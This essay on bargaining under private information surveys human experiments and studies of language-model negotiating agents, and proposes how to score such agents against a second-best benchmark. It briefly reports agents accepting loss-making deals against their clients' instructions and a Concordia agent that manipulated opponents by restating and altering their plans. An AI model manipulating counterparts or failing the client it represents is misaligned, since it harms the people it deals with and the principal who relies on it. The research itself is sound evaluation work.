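Laboratory experiments avoid estimating valuations, because the experimenter assigns them and pays subjects according to their profits. The standard experiment uses the split-the-difference auction with uniform valuations, where self-interested traders capture at most 84.4% of the first best in equilibrium. In Radner and Schotter's *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* and several later experiments, subjects made offers close to those in the linear equilibrium.

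People bargain more efficiently when they can talk first. In Valley, Thompson and colleagues' *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (2002), pairs who talked before making offers exceeded the equilibrium's efficiency, especially when they talked face to face. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compared face-to-face conversation, written messages and no communication in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, and also report that communication helps people do better than economic theory predicts.

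Theory gives little reason to expect this. The limit of 84.4% already covers procedures that include conversation. Crawford's (1998) *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* explains why talk that costs nothing and binds nobody should convey only limited information. If two people want the same outcome, one can tell the truth and the other can believe it. If their interests are directly opposed, the listener should ignore the speaker. If their interests partly align, the speaker may be deliberately vague, for example by revealing only that a valuation is high or low. A buyer and a seller both want a worthwhile deal to succeed but disagree about the price, so they have a reason to mislead each other about their valuations.

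Valley and colleagues found that the pairs used the conversation to agree on a single price that reflected both valuations, and that each person then submitted that price. If a seller who values the good at $60 and a buyer who values it at $80 both offer $70, they trade, which they would not have done in the linear equilibrium.

Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, recorded how often buyers and sellers told each other the truth about their valuations and costs. The seller's cost was 10 or 70 and the buyer's valuation was 30 or 90, each equally likely. Sellers at 70 and buyers at 30 had little to gain from a deal, and 94% of them told the truth. Sellers at 10 and buyers at 90 had a lot to gain, and only 56% of them told the truth, while 36% falsely claimed a cost of 70 or a valuation of 30.

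A buyer who values the object at 90 has an incentive to lie. If he and the seller are both honest, he pays 50 when her cost is 10 and 80 when it is 70, so he gains 25 on average. If he claims a value of 30 and an honest seller believes him, he pays 20 when her cost is 10 and doesn't trade when it is 70, so he gains 35 on average. But if a seller whose cost is 10 also lies and claims a cost of 70, the two will appear to have no reason to trade, although they could have gained 80 between them.

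In this experiment, talking raised efficiency but did not eliminate failures. When the stated figures allowed a deal, 89% of pairs agreed on one price, and both traders kept 86% of these agreements. Some subjects truthfully said they had little to gain, but their partners did not believe them. As with the six-week delay, people who told the truth were worse off because others would make the same claim falsely.

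Messages also help outside the laboratory. In May 2016, eBay's German site began to let desktop users, but not yet mobile users, attach a message to an offer. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, compared the two groups before and after the change and estimated that the option reduced breakdowns by 14% among those who wrote messages because they could. People began writing messages immediately, but the benefit took time to appear. The texts suggest that frequent users were learning what to write, which would not have been necessary if agreement had required only goodwill.

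In *Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets*, Comola and Fafchamps (2025) ran a laboratory market in which players could make several transactions without seeing each other's bids. Bargaining doubled efficiency compared with a procedure without it, and buyers benefited most. Efficiency still suffered because buyers bargained harder than sellers, and because some players pushed too hard for a larger share of a gain whose size they did not know.

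### What the subjects may have wanted

Pairs who on average exceed the equilibrium limit cannot all be self-interested traders playing an equilibrium. They may have cared about each other's profits, but they may instead have disliked lying, felt obliged to be open in return, or failed to notice that lying would be profitable. Larsen mentions similar explanations by Bazerman and colleagues, including that people may be poor at imitating someone with a different valuation.

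Possajennikov and Saran's experiment gives some evidence that people dislike lying. In some sessions without conversation, they asked subjects to submit a bid or an asking price. In others, with the same rules and payoffs, they asked subjects to state their valuation or cost. Among traders with little to gain, the second wording raised the rate of honest answers by about 9.5 percentage points in the later rounds. A trader who cared only about how much each side earned would have had no reason to respond to the wording. Traders with a lot to gain answered honestly only about 7% of the time under either wording.

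Dishonest offers are just as hard to interpret. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that people continue to shade their bids even when honesty would earn them more, whatever the other side does. The shading may therefore come from habit or a misunderstanding of the rules instead of selfishness.

People can make offers near the linear equilibrium without having worked it out. Possajennikov and Saran note that the same average offers would result if a quarter of traders chose the best response to an opponent who picks offers at random, and the rest chose the best response to those traders. Their own game had a fully efficient equilibrium even without conversation, but the subjects did not reach it. They only partly adjusted their offers toward what would have worked against earlier opponents. Worthwhile deals can therefore fail because people have limited foresight, even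 when private information still allows fully efficient trade.

Motives are even harder to infer from field records. A dealer who turns down $6,000 for a car worth $5,500 to her may expect a better offer, misjudge the buyer or dislike him, and all three refusals look the same in Larsen's data. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change one condition at a time, such as whether the dealer knows who the buyer is, while keeping the valuations and bargaining rules the same.

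## Bargaining by language-model agents

Experiments with language models allow controlled comparisons that are not possible with records of human bargaining. A researcher can assign the valuations, have one model bargain over hundreds of items, and then repeat the same negotiations with another model in its place. If the second model closes fewer deals, the cause must be how it bargains, because the items, valuations and opponents are the same.

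### A tournament among five models

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations of this kind for *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). They used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3-0324. All five models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items from Craigslist and Amazon. The buyer valued the item more than the seller did in 400 cases and less in the other 200. Each agent knew its own valuation and could look up the item's past high and low prices. The seller posted a price, and the two then took turns making binding offers, accompanied by messages, for up to ten rounds. Every agent's prompt contained instructions to maximize its own profit and never accept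 a loss, along with suggested tactics such as an aggressive opening.

The results for the 400 worthwhile deals, averaged over all opponents, are:

| Model | Deals closed as buyer | Share of gains as buyer | Deals closed as seller | Share of gains as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 47.2% | 95.6% | 77.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96.7% | 44.9% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 34.1% | 95.2% | 57.7% |
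| DeepSeek-V3 | about 94% | 35.1% | about 92% | 49.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.4% | 24.3% | 94.9% | 57.6% |

The shares of gains count only completed deals. Sellers usually got more than half, partly because they named the first price.

Among the models, o3 got the best prices and lost the fewest deals, though one might expect a tough negotiator to lose more. As a seller, it opened at about three times its valuation, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded an average of 55% of its remaining profit margin per round. For an item it valued at $100, it would open at $304 and next ask for about $192. The high opening left room to charge eager buyers more, so o3 kept 88% of the gains against Gemini-2.5-Flash but only 68% against another copy of itself.

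Among sellers, o3's lead over GPT-4.1 in closing deals is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that o3's high opening offers made deals less likely. Gemini-2.5-Pro opened lower than o3, conceded more slowly, at 43% per round, and closed the fewest deals of any seller.

Gemini-2.5-Flash was the most accommodating buyer, conceding 67% of its remaining margin per round, but it also closed the fewest deals. It missed 272 of 2,000 worthwhile deals, while o3 missed 40 against the same sellers and over the same items. Private information cannot explain this difference, because both buyers faced the same uncertainty. Ill will is also an unlikely explanation, because Flash gave up more of the gains than any other buyer and, as a seller, closed nearly 95% of worthwhile deals. As a buyer, it also ended negotiations after the fewest rounds, and Bergemann and colleagues link the missed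 deals to walking away. The tournament cannot show which habit caused the failures, because it included only five models, which differ in many ways.

### How many failures the theorem would excuse

Bergemann and colleagues do not compare the agents with the second best, but one can calculate it from the valuations they used. For a Craigslist item listed at $100, they drew the seller's valuation uniformly from $30 to $45 and the buyer's from $20 to $105, so trade is worthwhile in 79% of cases.

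If self-interested traders knew these ranges, the second-best rule would allow a sale whenever the buyer valued the item at least $7.19 more than the seller did. Traders would get 99% of the possible gains but complete only 89% of the worthwhile deals, and no equilibrium of any voluntary procedure could complete more. This limit is lower for items whose past prices varied less.

The agents closed about 94% of worthwhile deals overall, which is above this limit. They could exceed it because they were not playing an equilibrium based on the ranges from which the valuations were drawn. They could look up past prices but not those ranges. Some agents also gave away gains they could have kept, as o3's results against the same opponents show.

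As a buyer, Flash missed 14% of deals, not far above the 11% that the second-best rule would lose on Craigslist items. But the rule loses only deals worth less than $7.19, while an agent that quits early may lose one worth $50. Comparing the agents' losses with the rule's in dollars would require knowing how much each missed deal was worth.

### Training that changes the deal rate

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to bargain. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. They then bargained against GPT-4.1 and learned through reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that earns a higher reward more likely.

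Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gains in most tests but usually reduced the number of deals. For example, the smaller model's share as a seller against GPT-4.1 rose from 32.5% to 60.6%. Reinforcement learning then largely reversed both changes. The larger model's deal rate as a seller shows the swing most clearly:

| Stage of training | Worthwhile deals closed with GPT-4.1 | Worthwhile deals closed with o3-mini |
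|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | 41.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The reversal is explained by the reward, which gave an agent points for using the software correctly and making consistent offers, plus its share of the gains if it made a profitable deal. The agent earned nothing for walking away, even when no good deal was available. Holding out for a better price therefore risked losing all of the reward for profit, so the models learned to close deals.

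The reward did not depend on how much the other side gained, so the return to a 99% deal rate is no evidence that the model had come to care about buyers. The earlier fall to 49%, when the model had learned to hold out but not when to stop, did not serve its client either. Before training, the larger model closed 97.3% of worthwhile deals with GPT-4.1 and kept 39.4% of the gains from them, or about 38% of all possible gains. After imitation, sellers' average shares ranged from 51% to 68% across price levels, but even at 68%, a model that closed 49.3% of the deals would keep only about 34% of all possible gains.

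The smaller model did not fit this pattern as a buyer. Before training, it closed only a little over half of the worthwhile deals, and imitation raised both its deal rate and its share. It had bargained so poorly that the transcripts may have taught it basic competence more than toughness.

### Delay when only the buyer has private information

In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, agents lost nothing by waiting. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, penalized delay and compared the agents' behavior with an equilibrium. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

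A supplier makes a product at a known cost of $30 per unit, and a retailer sells it at a known price of $60. Only the retailer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, and the supplier considers the two equally likely. They bargain for up to ten rounds over a quantity and a total payment. Each side's profit shrinks with every round by a percentage that both know, which ranges from 10% to 60% across tests.

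The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply here, because only the buyer has private information and both sides know that trade is worthwhile. The supplier could let the retailer order any quantity at $30 per unit. The retailer would then order the efficient quantity, which is 80 units if demand is high and 40 if it is low, for a gain of about $2,161 or $961 respectively. The supplier would break even, and the two sides would not need outside money or delay.

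But a self-interested supplier would want a share of the gain, and a retailer with high demand has a reason to claim that demand is low, which can cause some delay. In Liang and Xu's benchmark equilibrium, the parties agree in the first round if the retailer makes the first offer. If the supplier makes it, a retailer with low demand waits until the second round to make a counteroffer. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average, and the delay costs 3.6% of the first best.

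The agents took much longer:

| | Agreement | Rounds | Share of first best before delay costs | Share after delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

Delay cost between 21% and 34% of the first best, depending on how quickly profits shrank. Poor contract terms, failed deals and loss-making contracts cost another 4.6% on average. Failed deals alone cost only 1.1%, so counting agreements would have missed almost all of the loss.

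Private information explains little of this delay. When retailers opened, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand for 41.6, so their first offers largely revealed their demand. Yet these negotiations lasted an average of 2.97 rounds, almost the same as the 2.99 when the supplier opened without knowing the retailer's demand. Suppliers who opened asked for 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between 40 and 80, which suits neither type of retailer. A supplier playing the equilibrium would have made an offer that only a retailer with high demand would accept.

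Some of the extra rounds reflect skill at getting a better price. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. As the supplier, GPT-5.2 held out for 2.46 rounds on average and kept about 65% of the gains. When the roles were reversed, GPT-5-mini settled after 2.03 rounds and kept 48%. GPT-5.2 was serving its own client, which can explain its behavior without assuming ill will.

Models that chose quantities well were not always fast. Qwen3-Max reached 98.7% of the first best before accounting for delay, but it took 3.75 rounds, which left only 50.8%. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which was in the weakest group, reached the same share in 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%.

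The delay costs are partly artificial, because a round between two programs takes seconds. Liang and Xu use them to test how agents respond when waiting is costly, and the response was weak. Bargaining lasted 4.02 rounds when the prompt mentioned no cost of waiting and 3.39 rounds when each side lost 10% per round.

### Agreeing to a loss

A deal rate is a poor measure of cooperativeness because it usually counts every agreement, including those in which one party loses money. For 200 items in the tournament, the buyer's value was lower than the seller's, so any deal would harm at least one side. If a seller who values an item at $60 sells it for $45 to a buyer who values it at $50, the deal rate rises, but the seller loses $15 and the buyer gains only $5.

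Even a seller who cared about the buyer's money as much as her own would refuse this sale, because the two together lose $10 on it. She could instead give the buyer $5 and keep the item, which would leave the buyer just as well off and cost her $10 less.

Sellers accepted a loss in 55 of the tournament's 5,000 negotiations over such items, and o3 was the buyer in 50 of those. These included all 23 of GPT-4.1's losing sales and all 19 of Gemini-2.5-Flash's. As a seller, o3 never accepted a loss. The firm bargaining that got o3 good prices apparently also led weaker sellers to accept prices below their limits. But o3 did not know those limits, so the sales do not show that it meant to cause a loss.

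Liang and Xu found loss-making contracts in 19.2% of the weakest models' agreements, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36.2%, followed by Qwen2.5-14B at 20.0%. These are the only two of the nine models that do not reason step by step before answering. The third model in the weakest group does, and its rate was 2.9%. The two models that do not reason this way are also older than most of the others, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of other improvements.

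The pattern of losses in this experiment suggests that agents made errors rather than altruistic sacrifices. A worthwhile contract was always available, so an altruistic agent might in principle have accepted a small loss to give the other side a larger gain. But in 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the retailer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue, which is hard to calculate when demand is uncertain. The supplier, which only had to compare the payment with a known cost, took the loss in the other 29. Retailers with low demand, who had less room for error, accepted losses more often than those with high demand.

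The agents had instructions to refuse contracts that would lose their client money. An agent that accepted such a contract failed its client, whatever its attitude to the other side. Counting only contracts that lost neither party money lowers the weakest models' success rate from 96.8% to about 78% and leaves the strongest models' rate at 100%.

Training can make language-model agents more likely to accept deals at a loss. The reward used to train the Qwen3 models gave no profit points for either a loss-making deal or walking away. In negotiations with o3-mini where no worthwhile deal existed, the smaller Qwen3 model accepted a loss as a seller 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation, and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The larger model stayed at or below 0.25% throughout. Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty for deals at a loss.

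### Friendliness, toughness and generosity

A friendly agent may still be pursuing only its own interest. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, an apartment lease and a job offer. According to MIT Sloan, the published version covers more than 180,000.

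Vaccaro and colleagues had another model rate how much each set of instructions emphasized warmth, which includes friendliness and empathy. Warm agents reached more deals. They also earned more overall in the lease and job negotiations, where the parties could trade concessions on one issue for gains on another. But warm agents earned less per deal than colder agents did. Agents with dominant instructions claimed more per deal. The revised abstract of *Advancing AI Negotiations* adds that long conversations were often associated with a failure to agree, and lists strategic concealment among the tactics that existing negotiation theory does not fully explain.

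The contestants competed for prizes, and their score depended partly on the impression their agent left on the other side, so they could have purely selfish reasons to write a warm prompt. The extra deals are also hard to interpret without knowing how many were profitable for both sides, since GPT-4o-mini accepted losses most often of the models in Liang and Xu's experiment.

Being friendly is different from conceding quickly, since an agent can thank the other side, ask about its needs and still hold firm on price. These results therefore need not conflict with Gemini-2.5-Flash's poor record as a buyer.

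How generous a model appears can also depend on its role. When two copies of Qwen3-Max bargained in Liang and Xu's experiment, the retailer took 91.4% of the gains, so the same model would look generous as a supplier and greedy as a retailer. Against the strongest models from OpenAI and Google, Qwen3-Max kept 27.3% of the gains as a supplier but about 60% as a retailer. A general concern for the other side would have appeared in both roles, so weakness in bargaining as a supplier is a better explanation.

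Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real goods and owners. In December 2025, a Claude model interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Agents then traded on their behalf without consulting them again. In the market whose trades the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of them, each employee had an equal chance of getting the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. Across all four markets, where the median price was $12, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less. A folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

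The employees did not notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the average deal 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave that instruction. In this market, an agent's results depended more on its ability than on how aggressively its owner wanted it to bargain. But the participants were colleagues who volunteered, and the results do not show how many worthwhile trades the agents missed.

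An agent whose proposals are often rejected can still bargain well. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), from Google DeepMind, compares 216 people, several language models, and statistical agents that update their beliefs about the other players. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals that others frequently rejected, but they gained the most. People and language models achieved similar total gains within their own groups, although they traded differently.

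### Honest rules and fair shares

People sometimes bid less than their true valuation even when bidding honestly would earn them more, and language models may do the same. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two of Meta's Llama models in an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, bidding one's true valuation is best whatever the others do. One model's winning bid was exactly its valuation of 90 in all 30 trials. The other's winning bid matched its valuation in only one of 30 trials, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

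In all 60 trials, the item went to the bidder who valued it most, so checking only the outcomes would have revealed no difference between the models. Sixty trials is a small sample, and the agents were small models in a simple auction.

Albayaydh and Zhao also had pairs of agents divide 100 units each of two goods. In the basic version, one agent values the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other does the reverse. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its valuations private. If each agent takes all of the good it values more, their combined value is 400, the maximum. An even split of both goods looks fair but yields only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

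When the agents bargained in free conversation and reached an agreement, they achieved 75–76% of the maximum on average, about what an even split would yield. A fixed format for offers raised this to 76–84%. Agents that split everything equally can seem cooperative and still miss a deal that would give each of them a third more.

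## How to score negotiating agents that hold private valuations

A researcher who sets up a negotiation between two agents knows both valuations, while each agent knows only its own. The researcher can therefore compute the best outcome the agents could have reached and measure how far short they fell. Albayaydh and Zhao do this with an efficiency ratio, which divides the total value of an agreement by the largest total that someone who knew every valuation could have found. The ratio correctly describes the outcome, but it would be an error to treat it as a measure of how cooperative the agents are, because they did not know which agreement had the largest total.

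The same error can occur with a single offer. In Softmax's *Negotiation Games*, AI players divide a pool of books, hats and balls. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, but the players may value the items differently, and each player's values are private. Suppose the pool has one book, two hats and three balls. The first player values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at nothing, and offers to keep the book and hats and give the other player the balls. If the other player values each ball at 3, the offer is worth 9 points to them and looks generous to a spectator who sees both sets of values. If the other player has the same values as the first, the offer is worth nothing to them and looks greedy. The first player had the same information and made the same offer in both cases.

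### Distance from the frontier in two competitions

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition is a recurring contest in which programs bargain over several issues at once. As Bergemann and colleagues note, the agents' utility functions are predefined, so an evaluator can list every possible agreement and draw the Pareto frontier. A common measure of an agreement's quality is its distance from the nearest point on that frontier. But in the competition's usual two-player format, each agent has access only to its own utility function and must estimate its opponent's from the offers it receives.

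In the uniform example, where both valuations lie between $0 and $100, every price between the two valuations is on the frontier, so a completed deal has a distance of zero. If a $40 seller and a $70 buyer fail to trade, the distance is $30 divided by the square root of 2, or $21.21. Honest traders who split the difference would average zero. Self-interested traders in the best equilibrium would average $1.84 per meeting, and no voluntary procedure without outside money has an equilibrium with a lower average. An evaluator who expected cooperative agents to average zero would count the $1.84 against the self-interested traders.

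Some losses also don't affect the distance measure. If the seller who values the item at $40 accepts $35 from the buyer who values it at $70, she loses $5, but the outcome is still on the frontier because a higher price would leave the buyer worse off.

The Concordia Contest, held at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, aimed to measure cooperation directly. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals that bring mutual gains, across many settings and partners. They designed most scenarios so that an agent would do well if and only if it took opportunities for such gains. They rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest and 1 the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. The average agent scored 0.426.

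In one of the five environments, two to four merchants haggle over the price of fruit. Smith and colleagues label each environment with the skills it requires, but they give the label "hidden information" to the one in which friends choose a pub, not to haggling. They do not say whether the merchants know each other's valuations. If the merchants do not, even agents that bargained as well as self-interested agents can would on average fall short of the maximum. The evaluator would then need to know the second best for haggling to tell how much of the shortfall was avoidable.

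Rankings are less vulnerable to this error than absolute scores, because all 25 teams' agents faced the same scenarios. The agents also ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and Smith and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the model's limitations.

A high rank is still weak evidence of goodwill, since an agent's score depended on its own returns. One contestant described an agent that manipulated its opponents by repeating and altering their stated plans. An agent may also fail to make a deal without showing ill will. Smith and colleagues had a language model summarize how agents behaved, and the summary attributed "cooperative intent" to a merchant whose failure to reach a deal could not have helped its score.

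### Choosing the denominator

An evaluator can divide the agents' gains by the first best, by the second best, or by the gains in the best equilibrium of the bargaining protocol they actually used. In the uniform example, the three choices give the following scores:

| Traders' behavior | Expected gains per meeting | Divided by first best | Divided by second best | Divided by protocol's best equilibrium |
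|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed offers, both honest | $16.67 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Sealed offers, one honest and one shading | $15.89 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Sealed offers, linear equilibrium | $14.06 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Seller names a final price, both self-interested | $12.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Sealed offers, both mildly spiteful | $11.81 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The mildly spiteful traders, who count each dollar the other side gains as a loss of 25 cents to themselves, score 0.84 against the second best. Self-interested traders get the same score against the first best, so a score of 0.84 means little unless the evaluator states which benchmark it uses. The self-interested pair would look even worse if the evaluator counted deals instead of dollars, since they close only 56% of the beneficial deals.

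Dividing the total value the agents achieved by the first best shows how much they lost, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to look for a better system. It does not show whether they could have avoided the loss.

Dividing the agents' gains by the second best shows whether they did as well as self-interested traders could have done under any voluntary protocol without outside money. The score can still penalize them for a poor protocol. When the seller names a final price, self-interested traders score 0.89 even if neither makes a mistake, because the protocol the evaluator chose wastes some of the gains. Dividing by that protocol's best equilibrium instead raises their score to 1.

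The best equilibrium is often hard to find, though. Even the simple sealed-offer auction has infinitely many equilibria, and a free conversation over ten rounds allows far more strategies. The second best is easier to compute and is an upper limit for every such protocol, so it is usually more practical. An evaluator who has chosen a simple protocol can report both.

A score reliably above 1 on the second best shows that the agents, like the people who talked before making offers, are not all self-interested traders playing an equilibrium. But the score measures the pair's joint performance. An honest agent and one that shades together score 1.13, although the honest agent earns only $5.21 of their combined $15.89. To find out which agent is responsible, an evaluator has to pair each with several other opponents and record each side's gains separately.

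### Why one failed deal says little

Suppose a seller values an object at $60, a buyer values it at $80, and they fail to trade. Measured against full information, they scored $0 out of a possible $20. But self-interested traders in the linear equilibrium never complete a deal worth less than $25, and mildly spiteful traders never complete one worth less than $35.71. Either kind of pair would have failed here, so the failure is no reason to favor one explanation over the other. It is evidence against both traders having been honest.

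A failed deal worth $30 would point toward spite, but only weakly, because a poor equilibrium could also explain it.

The evaluator also cannot divide a single result by the second best. For the $60 seller and the $80 buyer, the second-best rule also produces no sale, so the score would be zero divided by zero. The second best is an average over all possible pairs of valuations, so a fair score must average over them too.

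An evaluator needs many meetings to get a reliable average. Across 30 meetings, a pair that followed the linear equilibrium exactly would usually average between about $5 and $23 per meeting. Dividing that average by the expected $14.06 would usually give a score between 0.38 and 1.62.

Applying the second-best rule to the same 30 pairs of valuations removes much of this noise. The equilibrium pair would then score exactly 1. An honest pair could never score below 1, because it completes every deal the rule allows. It would usually score between about 1.04 and 1.6 over 30 meetings, and between about 1.13 and 1.25 over 400.

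Distinguishing self-interest from mild spite takes even more meetings, because the two pairs behave differently only when a deal is worth between $25 and $35.71. This happens in about 7.5% of meetings. An evaluator could draw valuations mostly from such cases, but that would change the prior and so the second best.

### A scoring procedure

An evaluator can avoid these problems by taking the following steps:

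1. Choose a distribution for each side's valuations, draw valuations from it, and tell both agents what it is.
2. Compute the second best for that distribution, and apply the second-best rule to the valuations drawn.
3. Repeat the negotiations with both valuations revealed to both agents.
4. Count deals in which one side loses money separately.
5. Report an interval for each score, and state what kinds of variation it includes.

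The agents need to know the distribution because the second best is defined for traders who know it. Liang and Xu met this condition by putting the payoff formulas, the demand distributions, the prior and the cost of delay in the prompts. They did not tell the agents which contract to offer or how to update their beliefs, so the test still measured how well the agents used the information. The agents in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament did not know the ranges of valuations, so comparing their results with the second best is less exact.

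The stated distribution must also match the cases that the evaluator uses. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) told bargaining agents that the seller's cost and the buyer's value were independent and uniform between 20 and 100, but kept only pairs for which trade was worthwhile. An agent that believed the prompt would expect a worthwhile deal to be possible in only half of all meetings, when one was possible in every meeting.

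Erdogan and colleagues chose 15 pairs, five of which had gains of 15 or less. If each agent knew only its own valuation and the stated distribution, the second-best rule would allow a sale only when the gain was at least 20, so all five of these deals would be lost. An evaluator who expected self-interested agents to close every deal would therefore expect more than is possible on average in any equilibrium.

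The evaluator should calculate gains from the valuations assigned to the agents, not from those the agents report. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* discusses a rule that maximizes the product of the agents' utilities. Under this rule, agents have an incentive to understate how much their goals are worth to them. A score based on such reports would hide the resulting losses. For example, if a seller who values an item at $60 reports $65, and a buyer who values it at $80 reports $61.67, their failure to trade would look efficient.

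### Computing the second best

An evaluator can compute the second best without solving for it by hand. For every pair of possible valuations, a computer chooses a probability of sale and an average payment from the buyer to the seller. It maximizes the expected value of:

*p*(*s*, *b*) × (*b* − *s*)

Here *p*(*s*, *b*) is again the probability of sale. The computer must respect two sets of conditions:

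- No buyer or seller expects to gain by reporting a different valuation.
- No buyer or seller expects to lose by taking part.

The seller receives whatever the buyer pays, so no outside money enters. All the conditions are linear in the unknown probabilities and payments, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve. With 50 possible valuations on each side, it has 5,000 unknowns, 4,900 honesty conditions and 100 participation conditions. Myerson's example has only eight unknowns, and the evaluator can check the program by confirming that it returns $33.33 for that example.

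The method also works when one trader's valuation gives information about the other's, but the solution may then rely on very large bets between the traders. Limiting how much any trader can lose keeps the benchmark realistic.

### Revealing the valuations

When both agents know both valuations, private information cannot explain a failed deal. Erdogan and colleagues ran this control with ten models, each bargaining with a copy of itself. In one condition the agents knew only whether a worthwhile deal existed, and in another they knew both exact valuations. With a limit of four messages, knowing the exact valuations raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%. With a limit of six, it raised Grok 4.7's from 80% to 100%.

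Grok 4.7 closed every deal once it knew the valuations, which suggests that its earlier failures came from uncertainty about the other side rather than unwillingness to agree. GPT-5.1 still failed to close 2 of its 30 deals, so something else must explain those failures.

The condition in which agents know only that a deal is worthwhile needs its own benchmark, because the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to it. The theorem assumes that the two valuations are independent, but here a seller with a cost of 80 knows that the buyer's value is above 80.

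Erdogan and colleagues' main bargaining score measures something else as well. It is 1 for an equal split and 0 for a failed deal or a deal in which one side gets everything:

4 × (buyer's gain) × (seller's gain) / (total gain)²

Grok 4.7's result on this score fell from 0.71 to 0.17 when the agents learned the exact valuations, even though its agreement rate rose to 100%. Every deal was on the Pareto frontier, but the division had become very unequal, mostly in favor of the agent that moved first. An evaluator who wants to measure both efficiency and fairness should report a separate number for each.

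The control can also introduce a new problem. In another experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, three buyers and three sellers made sealed offers at the same time, with no chance to revise them. Telling everyone all the exact valuations, instead of only how the buyers and the sellers ranked, reduced the gains in many cases:

| Model | Share of possible gains when agents know rankings | Share of possible gains when agents know exact valuations |
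|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

With exact valuations, sellers asked for prices further above their costs with every model, and buyers bid further below their values with all but one. This need not reflect ill will. Suppose a seller with a cost of $40 and a buyer with a value of $80 know each other's figures. Any price in between would suit both, but they can't agree on one before making their offers. If the seller asks $75 and the buyer bids $45, they lose a deal worth $40 between them.

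An evaluator should therefore run the control under a protocol that lets agents settle on a price. In a third experiment, where two agents exchanged goods, Erdogan and colleagues had another copy of the model act as a mediator. It saw the exact valuations and proposed a trade, which each agent accepted or rejected in private. With the mediator, the agents came close to the maximum total gain, while direct negotiation worked better when they knew only each other's rankings. The agents were evidently willing to accept efficient trades when someone else proposed them. However, the mediator was told to maximize the total gain and the negotiators were not, so the two setups differ in more than who has the information.

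### Losses, false failures and intervals

Revealing the valuations can also show why agents accept losses. In Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making offer 8.9% of the time when it knew nothing about the other side's valuation, 5.6% when it knew whether a worthwhile deal existed, and never when it knew both valuations. The prompt always included its own valuation, so a lack of information does not fully excuse these attempts, but it apparently made them more likely.

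Loss-making deals can easily look like cooperation. In one Concordia transcript, a merchant says she paid two coins for each of her bruised apples, offers them for one and a half, and then comes down to one and a quarter. A model-written summary of the transcript praised her flexibility and cooperative intent. The agreement lost her money if the apples were really worth two coins to her, but it may have been a good deal if she was bluffing or could not have sold them elsewhere. A scorer can tell which only by checking her assigned valuation.

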